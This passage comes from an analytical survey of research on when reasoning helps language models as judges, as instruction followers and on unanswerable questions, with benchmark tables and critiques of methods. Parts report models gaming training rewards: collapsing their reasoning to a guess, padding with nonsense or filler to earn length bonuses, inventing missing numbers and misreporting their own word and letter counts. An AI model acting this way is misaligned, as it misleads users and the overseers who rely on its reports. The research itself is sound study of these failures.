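| Reasoning model, high effort | 0.874 | 0.580 | 0.623 | 0.863 | 0.502 |

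Structured reasoning lowered the general model's score on three checks and raised it on title quality. Dong and colleagues conclude that reasoning often "actively degrades performance", which is strong wording for losses between 0.003 and 0.016. The standard deviation between runs was below 0.01, so the smallest loss can't be distinguished from variation between runs. The standard deviation also doesn't reflect how scores might change with a different set of test texts, and the paper does not say how many texts were used. With 500 texts, a gap of 0.014 would amount to roughly seven verdicts.

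The gain on title quality is just as small, and the model could barely do that check. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if the labels were evenly split.

The reasoning model is a different model, so comparing its two effort settings is more useful. High effort lowered the score by about 0.02 on query sensitivity and text quality, raised it by 0.016 on response sensitivity and made no difference on title quality.

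### Majority voting

Researchers often improve reasoning by sampling several answers and taking the most common one. This helps if the model is right more than half the time. If each answer has a 60% chance of being right, eight independent votes, with ties settled at random, give the right verdict 71% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, voting lowers the accuracy to 29%.

When Dong and colleagues tried voting on response sensitivity, the general model's score fell from 0.619 to 0.574 with structured reasoning but rose from 0.622 to 0.690 without reasoning. They suggest that voting reinforced unhelpful reasoning. However, voting raised the dedicated reasoning model's score at both reasoning effort levels, by 0.051 and 0.043.

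The rise without reasoning is also puzzling, because voting should have changed little. The single-answer test already used the model's most probable output at each step, and for a one-word verdict, a majority of eight random samples should usually give that same word. The gap between 0.690 and 0.574 is the largest in the table for the general model, but it depends on this unexplained rise.

### Two smaller models

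The results were quite different for two open models with 7 billion parameters. Each cell below gives macro-F1 without reasoning, with reasoning, and with reasoning after GRPO training on the check.

| Check | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Query sensitivity | 0.707 → 0.724 → 0.765 | 0.748 → 0.805 → 0.749 |
| Response sensitivity | 0.555 → 0.646 → 0.672 | 0.561 → 0.520 → 0.493 |
| Text quality | 0.402 → 0.465 → 0.490 | 0.458 → 0.512 → 0.558 |
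| Title quality | 0.505 → 0.518 → 0.535 | 0.544 → 0.539 → 0.519 |

Before any training, reasoning raised Mistral's score on all four checks and Qwen2.5's on two. Most gains were larger than the general model's losses, and the largest gain was 0.091.

Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to mathematical ability. They argue that Qwen2.5 and the proprietary models apply rigid, proof-like reasoning to questions about tone and sensitivity, while Mistral, which is weaker at mathematics, reasons more flexibly. The models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish this. Mistral may have had more room to improve, since it started below Qwen2.5 on every check.

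GRPO training, with a reward of 1 for matching the human label and 0 otherwise, widened the difference. Mistral improved on all four checks, while Qwen2.5 improved only on text quality. Two variants, Dr. GRPO and GSPO, scored slightly higher than GRPO throughout but still left Qwen2.5 below its starting point on three checks. Dr. GRPO removes adjustments for response length and the spread of rewards, and GSPO works on whole responses instead of single tokens.

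Part of Qwen2.5's loss could come from a mismatch between the reward and the score. The reward counts every text equally, unlike macro-F1. If few requests are insensitive, a model can therefore get more reward by choosing the common label more often, even as its macro-F1 falls. The labels for query sensitivity seem uneven, because a later version of Qwen2.5 had 90.6% accuracy but a macro-F1 of 0.851. The paper gives no accuracy figure for the GRPO version, so this explanation is a guess.

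### Reasoning collapse

During GRPO training, responses became much shorter after about 70 of the 400 steps. Qwen2.5's responses on query sensitivity shrank from about 300 tokens to about 170. Dong and colleagues call this reasoning collapse and describe the reasoning as heading towards zero length, though 170 tokens is still enough for several sentences.

They attribute this to how easy the label is to guess. A blind guess at a competition mathematics problem is nearly always wrong, so a model has to reason to get a reward, but a guess at a yes-or-no label is often right. If guessing is rewarded at least as much as reasoning, training doesn't encourage the model to keep reasoning.

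Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to one request, four with long reasoning and four that give the label almost immediately. Two of the long responses and three of the short ones are right. The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each wrong one about −1.29. The advantages total −1.03 for the long responses and +1.03 for the short ones, so training shifts the model towards short responses. If both kinds were right equally often, both totals would be zero, and any other pressure towards brevity could shorten the reasoning.

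### Three rewards for length

Dong and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by adding a length term to the reward. In the table, r is the reward for the label, L is the response length in tokens, and λ sets the strength of the length term. The target length was 1,000 tokens. Each result gives Qwen2.5's macro-F1, then its approximate response length.

| Reward | Formula | Query sensitivity | Title quality |
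|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.805 (300) | 0.539 (280) |
| Label only (GRPO) | r | 0.749 (170) | 0.519 (150) |
| Unlimited bonus for length | r + a bonus that grows with L | 0.210 (8,192) | 0.185 (8,192) |
| Penalty below the target | r + λ × min(0, L − 1,000) | 0.760 (990) | 0.525 (950) |
| Bonus only for correct answers | r + λL if r = 1 and L < 1,000; otherwise r | 0.851 (980) | 0.572 (960) |

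With the unlimited bonus, the model repeated nonsense until it reached the maximum length. The penalty stopped the nonsense, but the model wrote coherent filler and then guessed. Only the bonus for correct answers raised the score above its starting point on both checks.

The way each scheme rewards length partly explains the difference. Dong and colleagues set λ to 0.0002 for the correct-answer bonus. If the penalty used the same value, a wrong answer of 170 tokens would score −0.166, and padding it to 1,000 tokens would raise that to 0. The model could therefore increase its reward by writing more, without getting any more labels right. With the correct-answer bonus, a wrong answer scores 0 at any length, while a right one scores 1.034 at 170 tokens and 1.196 at 980. The bonus disappears at 1,000 tokens, so a right answer scores highest just below that length.

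This can't be the whole explanation, because both formulas reward extra length in correct answers equally. Going from 170 to 980 tokens adds 0.162 under either one. When all eight sampled answers are right, they all get the same correct-answer bonus, so their advantages depend only on length and the model still has an incentive to pad easy cases. Surprisingly, changing how the reward treats wrong answers, along with the cut-off at the target, raised macro-F1 from 0.760 to 0.851. Dong and colleagues did not test whether the longer reasoning influenced the verdicts.

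They also didn't train a version of Qwen2.5 to answer without reasoning, which the Princeton team did in its chat experiments, so training alone might have produced much of the gain from 0.805 to 0.851. They tried the length rewards on only one model and two of the four checks. On query sensitivity, the general proprietary model scored 0.901 with no reasoning and no extra training, so the trained Qwen2.5 would make sense mainly for a company that needs a small model of its own.

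### The persona test

Dong and colleagues suspected that reasoning style mattered, so they asked the general proprietary model to imitate 1,500 personas from a public role-play dataset. As each persona, the model wrote brief reasoning and a verdict for every text in a subset of one sensitivity check. The worst persona scored 0.416 and the best 0.792. The researchers interpret this gap as evidence that much of the error comes from a mismatched reasoning style, and propose training a model to choose a suitable persona for each request.

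The best score is a poor guide to what such a system could achieve, because the best persona was chosen after comparing all 1,500 with the human labels, and some would do well by luck. If the subset held 200 texts and every persona had a true accuracy of 60%, with independent errors, the best of 1,500 would still score about 72% and the worst about 48%. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole range, but a fair test would choose a persona on one set of texts and score it on another.

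A typical persona also seems to have produced worse verdicts on title quality than a plain prompt. Persona scores ran from about 0.33 to 0.65 and clustered near 0.45, while the plain prompt without reasoning scored 0.513 on the full test set. It is unclear from the paper which sensitivity check produced the 0.792. If it was query sensitivity, even the best persona scored well below the plain prompt's 0.901.

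### Judge models that compare two answers

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (September 2025), Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about reasoning. They used three small Qwen3 models as judges on RewardBench, a benchmark in which a judge picks the better of two responses to a request. They showed every pair in both orders because judges often favour a response for its position. The table gives accuracy with thinking off, then on.

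| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64.0 → 83.0 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 47.8 → 48.1 | 51.5 → 70.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.5 → 93.0 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 65.8 → 86.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.1 → 96.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

In ordinary chat, the 4-billion-parameter model was right in both modes in 93.43% of cases, only with thinking in 2.66% and only without it in 1.82%, so the mode hardly mattered. On Chat Hard, it was right only with thinking in 22.53% of cases and only without it in 3.96%. The benefit also depended on the model. Ordinary chat was hard enough for the smallest model to gain 19 points from thinking, but Chat Hard was too difficult for that model in either mode.

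Thinking also made the 4-billion-parameter model's verdicts less sensitive to the length and order of the responses. When the team lengthened the worse response without improving it, the verdicts stayed consistent 83.5% of the time with thinking and 73.9% without. When the two responses swapped places, thinking raised consistency from 83.4% to 91.3%. Thinking could therefore reduce the bias towards long answers that complicates many comparisons of reasoning modes.

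Jayarao and colleagues describe the extra computation as modest, with the total less than doubling for most comparisons. For the 4-billion-parameter model on ordinary chat, total computation rose by 47%. Most of the computation went on reading the request and both responses, but the computation for writing rose about fourfold. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the bill would be roughly 2.5 times as high, for a gain of one point.

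### Why the results differ

Most RewardBench pairs contain something for a judge to verify. In some Chat Hard pairs, for example, one response is well written but answers a slightly different question, and a judge that goes through the request step by step has a good chance of detecting this. In Netflix's checks, the model decides whether a single text satisfies a guideline. Careful annotators can disagree on this, so more analysis may not bring the model closer to their label.

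The Safety results come closest to Netflix's checks, because they also depend on a policy. Jayarao and colleagues gave the judge a written rubric describing a good refusal, including not repeating abusive language. With the rubric and thinking off, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 95.3, compared with 87.7 for thinking without the rubric, and it used less computation. The 1.7-billion-parameter model gained even more from the rubric, but the smallest model did slightly worse with it. Jayarao and colleagues did not test the rubric with thinking on, so the result doesn't show whether thinking would help a judge that already has clear guidelines.

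Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found a similar pattern with Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on three judging benchmarks. Reasoning helped most with mathematics and code, while judgements about safety and knowledge improved little or got worse. In the cases they examined, reasoning helped when the judge had to verify something, was redundant when the better response was obvious, and did harm when it introduced irrelevant considerations. With reasoning, one of the models used 3.4 times as many tokens on one set of comparisons and 11.2 times as many on another. Their non-reasoning prompt also asked for a short explanation, so they were comparing a little reasoning with a lot.

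The effect of reasoning depends on the model's ability as well as the task. The judges that gained so much from thinking were small, and Netflix's two small models also gained in six of eight comparisons. A large model may already detect most of what a small one needs reasoning to find. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025), GPT-4o picked the better Chat Hard response 79.1% of the time without chain-of-thought and 76.4% with it. The chain-of-thought was only a short, prompted explanation, so a trained reasoning mode might have done better.

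Newer models show a related split between factual and subjective judgements. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) tests how well judge models assess software agents that operate a computer. Judges generally did better at higher effort, and GPT-5.6-Sol at maximum effort identified the agent's current subgoal almost as well as people (97.0% against 98.4%). The exception was the more subjective question of whether a subgoal was feasible. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra generally did worse on it as effort rose, apparently because they overestimated what was possible.

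### Reasoning narrows a judge's scores

A judge model that scores a response from 1 to 9 assigns a probability to each score. Most software keeps only the most likely score, called the mode, but it can also calculate the mean. Suppose a judge gives two responses a 60% chance of a 7, with the remaining 40% on an 8 for response A and on a 6 for response B. Both modes are 7, but the means, 7.4 for A and 6.6 for B, show a preference for A.

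Wang and colleagues found that chain-of-thought removes much of this information. When GPT-4o scored single responses on RewardBench, the standard deviation of its score probabilities was 0.103 without chain-of-thought and 0.039 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. These equal about 0.8 and 0.3 points on the 9-point scale. For Llama-3.1-8B, the standard deviation fell from 0.101 to 0.060. Once the judge has written an argument for a 7, it assigns little probability to any other score, although a different argument might have led to a 5.

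With scores based on the mean, judges without chain-of-thought were more accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench was 72.7% with chain-of-thought and 79.3% without. With scores based on the mode, the gap was smaller (69.6% with and 72.2% without), and GPT-4o did slightly better with chain-of-thought. A developer who keeps only the final score would therefore lose less accuracy, if any, by asking for an explanation.

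The main exception was small models asked to pick the better of two responses without scoring them. On another benchmark, Prometheus-2-7B, a model built for judging, was right 75.4% of the time with chain-of-thought and 33.4% without it. This fits the gains Jayarao and colleagues found with small judges.

A wide spread in a judge's scores may not match how much people disagree. Wang and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a judge's uncertainty and disagreement among people. For GPT-4o scoring single responses, it was 0.24 without chain-of-thought and 0.21 with it. They used one reasoning prompt for each setting and one chain of reasoning per judgement. Sampling several chains and averaging the scores might restore some of the spread, as averaging helped systems that predict annotators' disagreement, but it would multiply the output tokens.

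### When false alarms are costly

The loss of spread matters most when a company can tolerate very few false alarms. For example, a moderation system might be allowed to block no more than 1% of harmless messages. Its developers would then raise the threshold so that the system blocks only messages the model rates as very likely to be unsafe. This works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong.

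In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested this at Apple on safety checks and checks for statements that a source does not support. Reasoning usually raised accuracy, unlike in Netflix's tests of the general proprietary model. But when false alarms were limited to 1%, a Llama-3-8B model fine-tuned for safety checks caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and only 13.8% with it.

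The cause was overconfidence. Without reasoning, the model gave many probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, and it tended to be less certain when it was wrong. With reasoning, most of its probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9, whether the verdict was right or wrong. In one example, Llama put the probability that a harmless message was unsafe at 0.09 before it reasoned and 0.99 afterwards. A threshold high enough to filter out that mistake would also miss many texts that really were unsafe.

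Netflix's macro-F1 scores don't reveal this problem because they use only the final yes or no. Asking the model to state its confidence didn't solve it either. On several datasets, that method caught no unsafe texts or unsupported statements within the 1% limit. Combining the probabilities from both modes worked better. It kept most of the accuracy from reasoning and most of the direct answer's ability to catch problems with few false alarms. The direct answer adds only a few output tokens to a check that already uses reasoning, though the model may have to read the text twice.

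## Keeping to instructions about format and length

Reasoning tends to help a model meet requirements that apply to the whole answer, such as a minimum length, but it tends to make the model worse at following rules that a single character can break, such as "no commas". These effects partly cancel out, so the average score can change little even when compliance with the rule a developer needs changes a lot.

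Rules about format and length are common in pipelines, which are fixed sequences of steps where each output feeds the next. For example, a shop might have a model write a product description, then pass it to software that prints a label. Many different descriptions would work, but the label holds only 50 words, so even a well-written description of 70 words fails. The software may also require JSON, a text format with named fields. A few lines of code can count words or find a comma, so researchers can measure this part of open-ended work without a judge model.

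### Prompted reasoning in older models

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models on two benchmarks. IFEval has 541 requests, each with one to three rules that a program can check. ComplexBench has 1,150 harder instructions with rules that can depend on each other, so a model that breaks one rule can also fail others. They prompted for reasoning by telling the model to think step by step about the rules, then give its answer under a separate label.

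Reasoning lowered the IFEval scores of 12 of the 13 models in the preprint's table, and the average across all 13 fell by 5.6 points. Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped from 90.6% to 90.2%. On ComplexBench, every model scored lower with reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 2.8 points with prompted reasoning but only 0.8 with its built-in thinking mode. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

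Li and colleagues also read the answers that changed. Reasoning helped when a rule went against normal writing habits. One request was for a cover letter ending in exactly "Call me at 631-481-4867", and Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a full stop only when it answered without reasoning. Reasoning hurt when the model concentrated on the content and went over a word limit, or added a helpful explanation that broke a rule.

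Two of Li and colleagues' examples of harm are weaker than they look. In one, the model had to repeat a request before answering and use no commas, but the request itself contained a comma. The answer with reasoning failed because it repeated the sentence with the comma, which the direct answer had left out. In the other, the model wrote an Italian haiku without commas, but Li and colleagues marked it as a failure because the reasoning contained some. A pipeline would normally discard the reasoning before scoring, as Liquid AI's evaluation system Pipette does. Li and colleagues say they scored the answer, so the haiku may be an isolated case.

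### Constraint attention

Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws the model's attention away from the rules. When a model writes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, and the weights add up to 1. GPT-4o marked the words in each request that stated a rule. The team then ran each model with and without reasoning and measured how much weight those words received while the model wrote its answer:

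constraint attention = average of a(t, j) over all answer tokens t and rule tokens j

Here a(t, j) is the weight that answer token t gives to rule token j, averaged over the parallel attention calculations in a layer. In the two small models whose results the preprint plots, constraint attention was usually lower with reasoning. On average, it fell further when reasoning made the answer worse than when reasoning improved the answer.

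Some of this fall occurs simply because reasoning adds tokens. Suppose a request has 100 tokens and the model spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far. Each rule token gets a weight of 1/100 at the start of a direct answer, but only 1/400 after 300 tokens of reasoning, even though the rules get as much attention as before relative to the rest of the request. The reasoning may also restate a rule, and the measure doesn't include attention to the restatement.

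Longer reasoning did not go with worse results, so dilution can't easily explain why attention to the rules fell further when models broke them. The correlation between the length of the reasoning and the effect of the reasoning on results ranged from −0.18 to 0.15 across models. But the link between lower attention and failure is only a correlation, and difficult requests could cause both. To show that low attention causes failures, researchers would have to raise the weight on the rule tokens and see whether the model breaks fewer rules.

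### Four remedies

Li and colleagues tried four ways to recover the lost accuracy:

- They added worked examples of successful reasoning to the prompt.
- They had the model check its answer against the rules and revise it if necessary.
- They asked the model whether reasoning would help, and used it only if the model answered yes.
- They trained a separate classifier for each model to predict when reasoning would help.

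The table gives IFEval scores. The averages cover the 13 models in the preprint.

| Method | Average | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 63.8 | 75.2 | 90.6 |
| Prompted reasoning | 58.2 | 59.0 | 90.2 |
| Reasoning with worked examples | 49.3 | 36.8 | 89.3 |
| Reasoning, then a check | 62.4 | 65.1 | 92.1 |
| Model chooses whether to reason | 57.5 | 59.0 | 90.4 |
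| Classifier chooses | 63.1 | 69.7 | 90.4 |

On average, none of the remedies beat answering directly. The classifier came closest, but Li and colleagues tested it on only half of the requests, so its score isn't strictly comparable. Checking and revising beat the direct answer for seven of the 13 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but lowered the scores of the weakest Llama and Qwen models further. Li and colleagues say the worked examples gave modest improvements, but they reduced the average by about nine points.

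Letting the model choose whether to reason worked much better on ComplexBench, where it improved every model's score over prompted reasoning. Llama-3.1-70B scored 66.8% with direct answers, 60.2% with reasoning and 66.7% when it could choose. Checking and revising answers lowered most scores on that benchmark.

### The same models with reasoning on and off

In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar tested trained reasoning modes on IFEval, using five Qwen3 models and four of Tencent's Hunyuan models. Kumar scored only the final answer, which passed if it met all the rules in the request.

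With reasoning, the pass rate fell by 0.6 to 3.5 points in the Qwen3 models. It rose by 1.5 to 3.3 points in three of the Hunyuan models and stayed the same in the fourth. Individual results changed far more often, on 10% to 20% of requests for Qwen3 and 19% to 24% for Hunyuan. With Qwen3-8B, about 28 of the 541 requests passed only with reasoning and about 35 passed only without it.

Senthil Kumar sorted the 25 types of rule by how reasoning affected Qwen3's compliance with them. Compliance improved or held steady for five "planning" types, including word counts, limits on how often a letter appears and a required number of highlighted sections. It fell for nine "precision" types, including avoiding commas, using only capitals, repeating the request exactly and ending with a set phrase. The other 11, including producing valid JSON, showed no consistent pattern.

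The planning and precision groups came from the Qwen3 results, so those results can't confirm the pattern. The four Hunyuan models are a fairer test, and all of them fit the pattern. With reasoning on, their pass rates rose by 11 to 20 points on planning rules and fell by 5 to 10 points on precision rules.

Answer length accounts for much of the loss on precision rules. Suppose a model that is avoiding commas slips once every 500 words on average. It has a 74% chance of writing 150 words without a comma but only a 64% chance of writing 220. With reasoning on, Qwen3's typical answer was about as long as before, but a few much longer ones raised the average by 11 to 67 words. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers with similar lengths, the loss shrank by roughly three-quarters:

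| Qwen3 answers compared | Share of pairs kept | Change on planning rules | Change on precision rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | +5.3 | −8.5 |
| Lengths within 30% | 58% | +4.5 | −1.6 |
| Lengths within 20% | 43% | +3.6 | −1.8 |
| Lengths within 10% | 24% | +4.7 | −2.3 |

This doesn't prove that length caused the other three-quarters. Breaking a rule can itself change an answer's length, for instance when a model adds commentary after the phrase that should end its answer, and the comparison leaves out those cases. In the pairs that the 20% limit removed, the loss on precision rules works out to about 14 points.

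Senthil Kumar also looked for the source of the failures inside the Qwen3 models. He copied internal values from a run that passed into one that failed, at the stage where the model reads the prompt. On average, this fixed 32% to 58% of failures on precision rules, depending on the model, and 14% to 40% on planning rules. He suggests that models often have the information needed for precision rules before they start to reason.

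However, the two prompts are identical up to the empty reasoning block that switches reasoning off, and a model's internal values for a token depend only on that token and earlier ones. The copied values should therefore have been almost the same as those they replaced. More likely, tiny numerical differences were enough to turn many failures into passes. If so, some of the results that changed between modes may be just as fragile and provide little evidence about reasoning.

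### A 50-word description without commas

Suppose a pipeline asks for a description of a desk lamp in exactly 50 words, without commas. This example is invented. A useful plan would be five sentences of ten words each, on the light, the brightness settings, the arm, the battery and storage:

> This folding lamp gives your desk a soft even light. Three brightness levels suit reading and drawing and late emails. The arm bends easily and stays wherever you leave it. One charge lasts twelve hours so you need no cable. It folds flat so it will fit in your bag.

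The plan turns one long count into five short ones, which are easier to get right. It helps much less with the comma rule, because the model could add a comma at any point. The natural way to write the second sentence is "Three brightness levels suit reading, drawing and late emails." That version adds a comma and is one word shorter, so it breaks both the comma rule and the word count.

Added text causes the same problem. If the model opens a 50-word description with "Here is your description, written in exactly 50 words:", the answer has 59 words, and the shop's label includes text meant for the developer.

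A good plan also doesn't guarantee the right length. In one of Senthil Kumar's examples, Qwen3-1.7B had to write two poems with at least 300 words in total. It planned 150 words for each and ended with the note "Word count: 300", but the answer had 247 words. In another, Qwen3-4B had to use the letter "i" fewer than six times. It counted the letter only in its planned headings and reported a total of five, but the answer contained 69.

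### Why newer models gain on IFBench

Recent models tend to do better with reasoning on IFBench, a newer test of the same skill. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues introduced it in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) because they suspected that models had learned IFEval's 25 types of rule without learning to follow rules in general. Its 300 prompts combine real user requests with 58 new types of rule. One rule, for example, requires a response to contain two statements for every question. When IFBench came out, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it, although many models were scoring over 80% on IFEval.

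*The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of recent models on IFBench. Across ten pairs, the reasoning versions scored higher on average, and their Token Economy Score (the gain in points divided by the token multiplier) averaged above 1. The paper left out an eleventh pair because the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.20 wrote 870,000 tokens, probably because it was stuck in a loop. Some pairs from the same developer may also differ in ways other than reasoning.

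Differences between the benchmarks probably explain part of the disagreement. Many IFBench rules involve counts, ratios or sentence structure, which resemble the planning rules that Qwen3 and Hunyuan followed better with reasoning. IFEval has more of the precision rules that they followed less well. Strong models also have less room to improve on IFEval, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet already scored over 90% without reasoning.

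The models and the type of reasoning differ too. Li and colleagues mostly prompted older chat models to reason, whereas Wani and colleagues compared models from 2025 and 2026, many with trained reasoning modes. Developers can now include format rules in reasoning training because a program can check whether a response follows them. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test the same models on both benchmarks with both types of reasoning.

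The developer also seems to matter a lot. Ai2 (2026), the research institute behind IFBench, reports that Grok 4.20 scored 82.9% on the benchmark with reasoning and GPT-5.5 scored 75.9% at xhigh effort. Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 scored only 54% to 59%, although Opus 4.7 was close to GPT-5.5 on a broader index of ability. The highest effort isn't always necessary, since Grok 4.3 leads Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page with 83.3% at medium effort.

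Training on format rules can make a model worse at open-ended chat. Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way and raised its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6, but its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Models trained this way tend to follow the rule even when it makes the answer worse, for example when asked for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice. Pyatkin and colleagues suggest adding a reward model's score to balance rule-following against answer quality.

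### Required reason fields and structured output

In JSON output, a required "reason" field can affect the label only if it comes before the label. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) found that when models that handle images and text gave the reason first, software had more trouble extracting their answers. Fine-tuning largely removed the problem.

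The clearest evidence that required fields can do harm comes from mathematics. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave GPT-4o-mini 100 competition problems and changed only how it had to respond:

| Required output | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Free text, step by step | 60% |
| Any valid JSON | 51% |
| JSON with fields for the known values, approach, checked steps and answer | 34% |
| A forced function call, usually with no reasoning before it | 10% |

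Stronger models may avoid this loss. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% both with free text and with the detailed JSON. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because it ran out of tokens before finishing. When Haiku reasoned in free text first and then converted its solution to JSON, it recovered about 80% of the loss.

The effect seems smaller on tasks closer to opinion. In Netflix's checks, asking a strong model for an explanation before its verdict barely changed its scores. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 2,160 tasks that involve reasoning about preferences. With the original instructions, 50.8% of answers had both the right decision and valid required content. Specifying the JSON explicitly produced nearly all of the gain, raising this to 95.8%, and adding an evidence field raised it to 97.0%.

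The best evidence on writing tasks involves LaTeX, a markup language for typesetting documents. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) had models complete 500 WritingBench tasks in free text, directly in LaTeX, or in free text that was then converted to LaTeX in a separate step. A judge model scored the results out of 100.

| Model | Thinking | Free text | Directly in LaTeX | Free text, then converted |
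|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 56.7 | 49.9 | 56.2 |
| | On | 56.6 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 51.5 | 37.8 | 45.4 |
| | On | 54.2 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | Off | 61.7 | 56.9 | 60.2 |
| | On | 71.1 | 63.2 | 70.0 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Off | 32.4 | 25.6 | 28.2 |
| | On | 35.6 | 29.1 | 22.7 |

Writing directly in LaTeX lowered every score. Removing the markup before judging made little difference, so the judge wasn't simply penalising the symbols. Thinking did not prevent the drop. In mathematics, a model can find the answer while it reasons and then copy it into the required format, but in a writing task the reader sees only the final prose, which the model still has to write in LaTeX.

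Thinking improved GPT-5-nano's free text by 9.4 points, much more than it improved any of the models in R2-Write's pilot study on the same benchmark. Converting the text to LaTeX afterwards recovered most of the loss for the three stronger models but required a second call. Conversion is riskier with a very small model, since SmolLM3-3B with thinking on scored lower after conversion than when it wrote directly in LaTeX.

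## Questions that are ambiguous or lack information

Training a model to reason often makes it worse at declining questions that have no definite answer, even when it identifies the problem in its reasoning. Changing the effort setting has a less predictable effect. Current models tested at several settings either guess about equally often at all of them or guess more at some and less at others.

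The right response depends on what is wrong with the question:

| Question | Problem | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Who played Annie? | Different actresses played her in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films | Ask which film, or name all three actresses |
| How much prednisone does my dog need at 5 mg/kg? | The dog's weight is missing | Answer conditionally (5 mg for each kilogram she weighs) and ask for her weight |
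| Who will win the 2060 US presidential election? | Nobody can know | Decline and explain why |

The first example comes from *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026), and the second is adapted from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). Researchers often call all of these responses abstention.

### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets, which contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions as well as answerable ones. Sixteen datasets cover general subjects, such as medical questions, web searches and moral dilemmas, and four cover mathematics and science. They made three of those four by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary exam problems. Some questions across the 20 datasets have false premises, ask for opinions, or have answers that may have changed since the model's training.

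A small judge model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified each final answer as an abstention or not. An answer counted as an abstention if it asked for a detail, covered several readings of the question or expressed clear uncertainty. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. The team also checked the abstentions and found most of them appropriate.

The judge matched human labels 88% of the time. Its prompt included a label for whether the model should abstain, which may have made the judge too generous. This applied to every model, so it probably doesn't explain the differences between them.

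The main comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models covers only two pairs: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and s1.1-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They also abstained less on mathematics and science, even though s1.1 answered more of the answerable questions correctly. When a problem lacked a number, the reasoning models often made one up.

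Both reasoning models learned from written examples of reasoning, so comparing these pairs doesn't directly test the effect of RLVR. Kirichenko and colleagues tested that effect with Tülu 3, whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Abstention fell after the RLVR stage. But on questions whose context lacked a necessary detail, it had already fallen sharply during the first stage, ordinary fine-tuning, so RLVR is unlikely to be the only cause of the decline.

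To test the effect of longer reasoning, the team stopped s1.1's reasoning at limits ranging from 512 to 4,096 tokens and made it answer. At higher limits, accuracy on answerable questions rose, while abstention stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. The distilled DeepSeek model showed the same trend, but results for OpenAI's o1 at different effort settings were mixed. The method may explain some of the fall, since a model interrupted after 512 tokens may abstain because it has not reached an answer.

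### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, made faulty mathematics questions in three ways:

- They wrote 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?"
- They swapped the final questions of 300 simple word problems, so that a story about Paco's cookies ended by asking how many pencils "she" has.
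- They removed a necessary condition from 582 GSM8K problems and 58 harder competition problems. In one original, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. Without the length of a sprint, nobody can work out his weekly distance.

The table gives results for the GSM8K problems. The first four columns compare the average response to the original problems with the average response after the team removed a condition. The last column gives the share of faulty problems on which the model abstained.

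| Model | Tokens, original | Tokens, faulty | Ratio | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 1.0 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 246 | 219 | 0.9 | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 519 | 2,302 | 4.4 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 2.6 | 16.5% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 3.9 | 23.7% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 2.4 | 55.7% |

The chat models (the first two rows) wrote about the same amount whether or not a problem was faulty, while the reasoning models wrote two to four times as much on the faulty problems. Most of the reasoning models, though not o1, also abstained less often than the chat models. The two Qwen models give the closest comparison because they share a base model. On faulty problems, the reasoning version used about ten times as many tokens as the chat version and abstained roughly half as often.

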